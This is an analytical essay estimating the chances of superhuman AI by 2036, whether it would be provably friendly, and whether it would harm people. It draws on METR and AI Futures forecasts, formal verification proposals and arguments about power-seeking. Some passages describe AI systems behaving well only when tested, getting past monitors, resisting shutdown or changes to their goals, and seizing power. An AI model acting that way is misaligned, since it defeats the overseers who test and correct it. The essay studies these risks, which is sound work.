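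Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and that the milestone requires 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. Reaching it takes seven doublings, which end in late 2027 at 89 days each, or in spring 2030 at METR's older estimate of seven months each. Requiring a horizon ten times longer adds ten months at the faster rate and less than two years at the slower one. All of these dates fall well within ten years, so a person who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2036 has to reject the extrapolation itself, not just dispute the numbers used in it.

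There are reasonable grounds for rejecting it. Second Thoughts argues that METR's study reveals little about AGI, because a model might complete year-long programming projects and still fail at jobs where nobody can easily check the result. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) concedes that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It adds that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

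A recent acceleration in AI progress may also come from a one-off improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models were a single invention, so to keep up the faster pace, companies need either more inventions of that size or a process that produces them more quickly.

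### Modelling research that speeds itself up

The AI Futures Model represents such a process. Its basic quantity is effective compute, the computing power that goes into an AI system, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. The modellers estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs and how fast a leading company will accumulate it. In the model, research accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, and effective compute grows faster. Beyond coding, the pace depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of judging which experiments are worth running.

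The dates therefore depend on when the modellers expect the Automated Coder to arrive. They originally estimated this from METR's time horizons, and in August they added revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they estimate how long the excess over 1 takes to double and extrapolate to the level of an Automated Coder. For example, if uplift is 2 today, the excess doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 17 (all invented numbers), the excess has to grow from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings, or two years.

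A model like this gives a probability distribution over arrival dates, and these distributions have been extremely wide. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, put a 10% chance on superintelligence arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance on its arriving after 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave 2028 and 2165 for the same probabilities. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that if the early routes fail, growth in chips and staff slows, and the remaining probability spreads over many later years. A forecast with a median of 2034 could therefore include a substantial chance that superintelligence does not arrive before 2100.

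### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was already speeding up AI research, and published their findings on 5 November (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace on well-specified tasks had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty.

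Before the report, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be strong because of an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not keep up. METR's researchers, who saw the internal figures, were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the improvement.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR also warned that the index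 may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

Evidence about individual workers is less reliable. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence. METR had reason to be wary of self-reports, because open-source developers in an earlier trial took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. For some of the same developers in a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut their time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit may be larger, because the developers and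 tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and calculated that this increase implied researchers had become more than twice as productive overall. He got this result with every economic model he tried, but some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

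Anthropic also rates how much of its research AI does, on a scale from AL0 (no involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share at AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision, rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. It adds that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured. METR likewise heard from staff that AI mostly assists researchers. So the evidence supports a considerable speed-up of work that people still direct, but it doesn't show that AI could carry on the research without them.

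### How the forecasters revised their dates

Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the increase in a 1.9-fold pace gives roughly the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

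The forecasters then tried several simple extrapolations of research taste, uplift and Anthropic's automation ratings, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match a lower estimate for May 2026 as well moved the median later, because fast growth was less typical of the remaining futures. All of the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

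The agreement between these calculations is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use information from one company, through METR's estimate, the employees' reports or the automation ratings. An error in that information would affect several results at once. Selecting the simulations that fit is also risky. It works if only the model's settings were wrong, but an observation that had a probability of less than 4% under the model is a reason to doubt the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and came to no firm conclusion.

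Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His view of the next ten years hardly differs from the AI Futures Project's, though they disagree about 2027.

### From AGI to superhuman AI

An AI that can do most jobs may still be a long way from one that far exceeds every human expert. The argument for a hard takeoff is that the first kind of AI will quickly build the second. Once AI can do AI research, a company can run many copies of its best AI system at once, and the systems they build will be better at research than they are.

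Whether this produces an explosion depends on how fast research gets harder. If the first doubling of capability after full automation takes three months, and each further doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take less than ten months, which is a hard takeoff. If each takes 110% as long, because the easy discoveries have gone, ten doublings take about four years. Nobody has measured this ratio for fully automated research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months. A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used as a check, gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements can sustain the acceleration without more chips.

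Sceptics doubt that condition. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. If experiments take up half the research time and nothing shortens them, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. Defenders of a hard takeoff answer that better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one. That is surely true to some extent, but, as Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* admits, no one knows how much this helps when there is far more talent than computing power. The post says self-improvement could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

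METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, training or experiments over the next 12 months, which counts against progress halting soon. However, the researchers changed their minds about particular bottlenecks several times and weren't confident of the result, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. A twofold speed-up is also compatible with a soft takeoff, since it would only shorten twenty years of progress to ten.

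Other obstacles might appear only near or above the human level. AI companies have plenty of human work to train on but no examples of work better than the best humans can do. Technology also usually advances by tinkering, with many people using one generation of tools before anyone can invent the next. However, programs for chess and Go went from beating professionals to beating everyone within a few years.

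The same writer gives separate forecasts for when AGI will arrive and how long superhuman AI will take to follow. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields follows in less than one year, 50% in less than four and 75% in less than ten.

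Drawing straight lines between his quartiles gives about a 55% chance of AGI by 2036. If the length of the gap is independent of when AGI arrives, the chance of superhuman AI by 2036 is about 32%. If an earlier AGI always means a shorter gap, the chance is about 45%. The two are probably linked, because self-improvement would both bring AGI sooner and shorten the gap.

His most demanding standard is an AI that could, given laboratories and factories, advance technology by a century in one year. His median estimate is that this arrives ten years after AGI, and the same calculation gives a 21–37% chance of it by 2036. By his numbers, the strongest kind of superintelligence is between a third and three-fifths less likely than AGI to arrive within ten years.

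| Forecast | Milestone | Published figures | Chance by late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | At least 35–65%, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | About 60%, on an assumed curve |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | About 55% |
| Astral Codex Ten | Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | Median gap of four years after AGI | 32–45% |
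| LEAP panel | AGI on a demanding definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Below 40% |

These forecasts are not independent, because the writer on Astral Codex Ten mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. His undated figures put the arrival of superhuman AI later than the project's November figures do.

### Pauses and shortages

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get P(A) from such a forecast, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown and the chance that superhuman AI arrives despite one. With invented values of 90% for arrival without a slowdown, 50% for arrival with one, and 40% for a slowdown, P(A) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%.

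The effect of a pause depends on its length and on when superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived. If it were due in 2028, a two-year pause would delay it to 2030, which would not affect a forecast for 2036. In the Astral Codex Ten figures, much of the probability lies close to the deadline, so delaying every possible arrival date by two years lowers the 32% to about 26%.

Support for a slowdown was greater in late 2026 than a year before. The Indian Express reported that Amodei had called for one and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. In November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training and proposed them as a measure for pacing the industry. An international pause looks harder. A post on Astral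 Codex Ten gave a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed one, even if the United States wanted it.

Shortages are different because modellers can include them in their forecasts. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model accounted for limited electricity, late data centres and scarce chips, and 一色 gives these as reasons why its dates were about four years later than the group's earlier ones. The Astral Codex Ten essay predicts a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. If AI research is not largely automated by then, the shortage could delay its automation by years, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher that arrived in 2027 would already be working on better ways to use the available chips.

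Members of the LEAP panel were asked when AGI would arrive, without excluding a slowdown, so each had to allow for pauses and shortages in a single answer. Some of the gap between their 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 may therefore come from different expectations about politics, as well as from different definitions and the six months of evidence between the two forecasts.

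## Whether it will be built without proof that it is friendly

On the strict reading, P(N | A) is the chance that superhuman AI, if it arrives within ten years, comes without a proof of friendliness. One careful developer can't make the forecast false. If a company proved in 2032 that its system was Friendly, and a rival released an equally capable system without a proof in 2033, the world would still contain a superhuman AI without a proof of friendliness.

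Yudkowsky imagined a perfect Friendly AI that "creates zero risk and causes no anxiety in the programmers", though he meant this as an ideal to consider before making any engineering compromises. A proof of friendliness would not reduce the risk to zero, because its assumptions could be false.

### What a proof contains

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

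Take a laboratory incubator that should stay at 37 °C, and let e(t) be the error in degrees after t minutes. Each minute the controller corrects half of the error, and then draughts or an opened door shift the temperature by some amount w(t) of at most 1 degree in either direction:

e(t+1) = 0.5 × e(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1.

This is the world model. If the samples die when the temperature is more than 3 degrees off, the specification is that |e(t)| never exceeds 3. The proof is that whenever the error is at most 2 degrees, the next error is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees, so an incubator that starts within 2 degrees of its target stays within 2 degrees forever.

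The range from −2 to 2 acts as a certificate. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a certificate as a compact mathematical object that implies the desired property and is far easier to check than to find. But if somebody leaves the door open and the temperature shifts by 3 degrees, an error of 2 can become an error of 4, and the samples die. The proof is still correct, but the room no longer meets its assumptions.

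Small doubts about the model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and each step is a minute, this lower bound is only 59% for a year and about 0.5% for ten years. The true chance of safety may be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

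The proof would still work if the controller were a small neural network, provided a verifier showed that the network's correction always leaves an error of at most 1 degree when the starting error is between −2 and 2 degrees. This kind of proof does not readily extend to a large network that talks to people.

| Part of the proof | Incubator | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | One equation and a limit on disturbances | How each reply affects its reader, and what the reader then does |
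| Specification | The error never exceeds 3 degrees | No reply causes harm, with "harm" defined mathematically |
| Verifier | Checks one inequality | Has to cover every possible conversation |

A chatbot that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 could receive 10^5000 different messages of 1,000 pieces. Nobody can test them all, so a proof that it is friendly would have to rely on some regularity inside the network that covers huge numbers of messages at once.

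Writing the specification is even harder, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world and the person who receives it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network. Engineers could also substitute something measurable, such as injuries reported by users, but a system that is good at planning may find ways to keep the number of reports low while people still get hurt.

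Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the incubator's, are at level 3, and a level 7 specification encodes everything humans might want in every context. A proof of friendliness for a superhuman AI would need a specification close to level 7.

### Goertzel's objections

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel once praised Yudkowsky's 2001 text as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", and he later held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. But in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI.

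He pointed out that a proof about a real machine relies on people's current understanding of physics, which changes. A proof also couldn't rule out aliens waiting for humanity to become clever enough to eat, an example he admitted sounds outlandish. The Singularity Institute later accepted the general point, after it had been renamed MIRI. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) begins with a 1979 encryption system that Michael Rabin proved secure on the assumption that an attacker can't factor a very large number.

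New physics is probably the smallest problem, though, because engineers are much more likely to be wrong about bodies and people than about fundamental laws. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear to be completely accurate under some conditions, including those in which today's AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within them. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

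Goertzel's objection to the goal itself has held up better. Even if somebody proved that a certain kind of AI always achieves a given goal, people would not know how to write "friendliness" as that goal. He thought that people understand human values mostly through experience and empathy, and that an AI would best learn them by interacting with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee.

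He also doubted that a provable design could run on any realistic computer. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computation to be practical. His design work and neuroscience led him to suspect that any highly intelligent system on limited hardware must be somewhat unpredictable, though he didn't claim to have proved it.

Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics by experiment before deciding what to do next. AI companies have taken an approach closer to his plan than to Yudkowsky's, although their early systems were chatbots.

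### The case for guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the best tool for controlling an AI more intelligent than its makers, because no amount of intelligence lets it prove something false. The AI would write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification written by humans. A simple checker would accept or reject the proof, so people would not have to understand or trust the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues put such a checker at a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect.

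Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" to verify easily, so they would instead use AI to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code that carries its own proof. Chips would be built not to run any program without such a proof. Every maker of powerful hardware would have to follow the same standard, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug.

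Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, in which software components verified by proof withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. Tegmark and Omohundro say that writing and proving such a system took people "gargantuan effort", and they expect AI to do this work quickly.

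Dalrymple and colleagues defend a broader family of methods, which they call guaranteed safe AI. They accept a proven limit on the probability of harm when complete safety can't be proven. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4%.

They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world but leaves them unstated. They add that an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would itself need an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI trying to seize power has to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has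 to exclude every plan that does harm. The AI's model might also be far too complicated for people to audit.

### How far verification reaches

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

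Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

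A reader complained that Dickson was attacking a much stronger proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest something narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That seems feasible, because the specification could be a list of those pathogens. But a machine that can't make anything on the list might still make a pathogen nobody has thought of, which is what people fear from a superhuman AI.

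Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden flaw in its wiring. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that comes with its own proofs and detects tampering, but someone would still have to inspect the factory that makes it.

Software can be hard to specify even when no biology is involved. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of verified code agreed that a programmer can prove that a program does what its designer wants. It is harder to prove that the program never sends an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the programmer would have to describe every way in which the rest of the world might break.

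Other critics argue that the limits of computation rule out a universal test for safety. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and launches a missile if P ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when P never stops, so a test that recognised every safe program would also solve Turing's problem. Steve Omohundro replied in the same comments that engineers need to verify only programs that they have designed to be verifiable. The incubator's controller is one such program. The reply is correct, but it doesn't apply to a large neural network that nobody designed in that way.

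Young claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the task of an AI verifying itself are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This too is a result about the worst case, and chip designers routinely check circuits with programs that solve another NP-complete problem. Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible, but they define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. An AI that did worse than people on one contrived question would not be AGI under that definition, but it could still be very dangerous. These theorems don't justify the claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it would be impossible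 to prove any such system safe.

The practical difficulties matter more over ten years, and some defenders of proof have responded to them by pursuing a different goal. When a reader asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he answered that he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. Secure power grids and laboratories might greatly reduce the harm a hostile AI could do, which would lower the later factors, P(H | A and N) and P(U | A and N and H), without making the AI Friendly.

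### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

A large public effort has changed its aim in the same way. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

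In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to work with its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the training to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems to concentrate on cybersecurity.

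Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient. By December, the £59 million programme was providing £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027, and none of its announced projects is meant to prove that a general-purpose AI is Friendly.

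AI may still make proofs much easier to produce. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with the software's size, and AI could change that. But as AI does more of the proving, more depends on whether people have written the right specification, and ARIA is still funding research into how to write one.

### What developers use instead

AI companies train their models to behave as people prefer, test them before release, and monitor them afterwards. Testers called red-teamers try to provoke harmful behaviour so that the company can correct it. This finds faults, but it can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

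Test results are also reliable only if future conditions resemble those of the test. A million miles without an accident is good evidence that a self-driving car is safe on similar roads, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A superhuman AI might be able to recognise a test and behave well only while being tested.

Monitoring can reduce the risk further. Two monitors that each miss one dangerous action in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand if they fail independently, but still one in a hundred if they have the same blind spot. Monitoring is also useful alongside a guarantee that rests on assumptions, because it can detect when an assumption fails. If the proof assumes that nobody leaves the incubator's door open, for example, a sensor can detect that someone has. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* remarked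 that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee, which is wrong for guarantees of this kind.

Companies have also written policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. Anthropic's original 2023 framework defined AI Safety Levels. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, and level 3 covered those that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some autonomy. The framework left level 4 and above, which roughly covered human-level and superhuman systems, to be defined later.

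A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and other dangerous equipment have long produced safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines how AI developers should write them. One published template is for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is often the easiest approach to support, because testers can look for the ability and fail to find it. This approach would not work for superhuman AI, which by definition has the abilities.

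A forecaster who accepts a good safety case as a guarantee will give a lower P(N | A) than one who insists on a proof. Even a good safety case looks hard to make for superhuman AI, since according to Hubinger, Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning it.

Much better automated proving, a law against running unproved systems, or a long pause could lower P(N | A). Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody has a 10% chance of finding a way to prove a superhuman AI Friendly before one arrives, and that there is a 50% chance that every developer then uses it. P(N | A) is then 95%. Doubling both numbers still gives 80%. On the strict reading, this factor is close to one for the next ten years, and plausible disagreements about it barely change the forecast. People disagree far more about P(H | A and N), the chance that an AI without such a proof would do harm.

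## Whether an AI without that proof would act against people

Part of P(H | A and N) comes from people who would order an obedient AI to do harm. But most of the argument is about AI systems whose makers want them to behave well and believe they will.

### Goertzel's four premises

In 2010 Goertzel used the phrase "Scary Idea" for a view he had encountered at the Singularity Institute, that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear written argument for it, so he put one together in his essay for the IEET from conversations and scattered online material.

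| Premise | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people, and might reuse their molecules for its own ends | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence may bring a sense of connection with other beings |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into having little respect for them | Doubtful, because human values have always changed and already take many forms |
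| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has plainly matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that point will be gradual |
| A hard takeoff that starts without a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist | No strong view, because the chance depends on features that experiments with early systems will reveal |

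Goertzel agreed that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises, but he complained that its supporters had shown only that something scary is possible and had given no argument that it is likely. It is fair to ask for such an argument, but his own answer about hard takeoffs leaves the question open, because he can't call the risk small if he has no idea how large it is.

The argument depends less on a hard takeoff than Goertzel's reconstruction suggests. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he wrote in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, on Overcoming Bias, that uncontrolled competition will inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who do things we dislike. He finds this acceptable because people's values also differ from their ancestors', and he thinks a world government set up to prevent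 it would be the greater risk. So a forecaster can reject the hard takeoff and still assign a high P(H | A and N), if a gradual loss of human values counts as harm.

### Random minds and carefully raised ones

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses an exchange in which Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued to Goertzel that a mind picked at random has effectively no chance of being Friendly. Goertzel thought this irrelevant and answered that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it with care, and integrate it into society. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, conceded that his colleagues commonly held the Scary Idea but had never published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

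A "random mind" also has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to pick one. One software developer pointed out on LessWrong that random computer code nearly always crashes or gets stuck in a simple loop, so an AI that can improve itself without destroying itself is already very unusual. The developer then argued for the opposite conclusion, that the simplest goal that keeps such an AI from harming itself might be a broad aversion to harming living things. The developer admitted that this was baseless speculation but thought the Scary Idea was too.

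These comments appeared under *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012), a draft that tried to make the argument Goertzel had asked for, about the kind of AI he wanted to build. It assumes that people will eventually lose control of the AI's goals and behaviour, so the outcome depends on the goals it has learned. Goals are made up of concepts, such as "person" or "happy". People can't fully define these concepts, and many slightly different versions of each would fit the way people behave. An AI without the human instincts for forming concepts would therefore probably learn different versions, and nobody could find the differences by inspecting it. On this account, an AI that had almost everything right but understood "time" differently might still destroy humanity.

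One reader objected that software often serves human intentions without sharing human concepts. Google Maps, for example, gives the right directions to a driver who wants to go to McDonald's. The reader argued that a superhuman AI should likewise be able to work out what people mean when they ask it to make them happy. The draft's author replied that people who learn why evolution made them hungry still feel hungry, even when they decide that eating would not serve that purpose. Similarly, an AI could know exactly what its makers intended and not want to do it.

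This reply correctly separates understanding from wanting. But it doesn't show that a training process good enough to teach understanding will fail to teach wanting, and most of the later dispute is about that.

### Goals and intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. As Tarsney (2025) explains it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, making an AI very good at choosing means to an end does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal (something it values for its own sake). A very intelligent AI might therefore not care about human welfare at all.

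Goertzel and Muehlhauser argued about an AI whose goal is to rearrange every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standards of somebody who didn't share it, and that such an AI would have no reason to change it. Goertzel then claimed that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligent system will run partly on other processes, which may cause its goals to drift away from ones like this. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument. Even if he is right, the AI's new goals might not include human welfare.

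A reader of Overcoming Bias used the example of a pocket calculator to defend the idea that goals and intelligence are independent. The calculator stores the problem in one place and solves it in another, so engineers could improve the solver without limit and still enter any problem they liked.

Trained networks may not work this way. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a separate "goal slot" is inefficient, because a system that could pursue any goal has to store information that is useless for its task. Developers generally get better results by training the whole network for its task. On this view, the network learns habits suited to particular situations, and a "goal" is a label people give to a pattern in its behaviour.

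Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, according to a classifier trained on past cases. If the system considers more and more plans, it will find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It won't start blackmailing the hospital's administrators. This is a good argument against assuming that every system with an internal objective will pursue it cunningly. It is a weaker argument against harm in general, because the patients would still go without surgery.

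The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone does not guarantee that an AI will be kind. It doesn't establish how likely an unkind AI is, because developers may be unlikely to produce some of the designs that are possible.

### Why different goals might lead to the same conduct

An AI could be indifferent to people and still leave them alone. The usual reason for expecting otherwise is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for a very wide range of goals. An AI with the goal of fetching coffee and one with the goal of proving theorems will both fail if somebody switches them off. Both can also do more with extra computers and money, and both have a reason to stop people from changing their goals. Tarsney notes that most of these means are forms of power.

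Goertzel rejected Omohundro's early version of this argument because he thought it relied on many AIs competing for resources, which he considered unlikely. However, the reasoning about coffee and theorems applies even to an AI with no competitors, as long as the AI chooses effective means to its ends.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument runs three claims together:

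- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents will in fact pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people would rob a bank, and even fewer want to rule the world. The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim on the list, but most statements of instrumental convergence support only the first.

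Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in s, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

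Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down stays in that state forever, so shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average reward. A junction leads to four rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them. It will choose the best room, and the best of four random rewards averages 0.8, so the junction has a power of 0.8. A very patient agent will prefer the junction to shutdown 80% of the time, because the highest of the five rewards is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms or in shutdown.

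Turner and colleagues proved a more general version. If one choice offers all the options of a second choice and more, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first choice as favour the second. They concluded that such agents would tend to avoid being shut down, and conjectured that the agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

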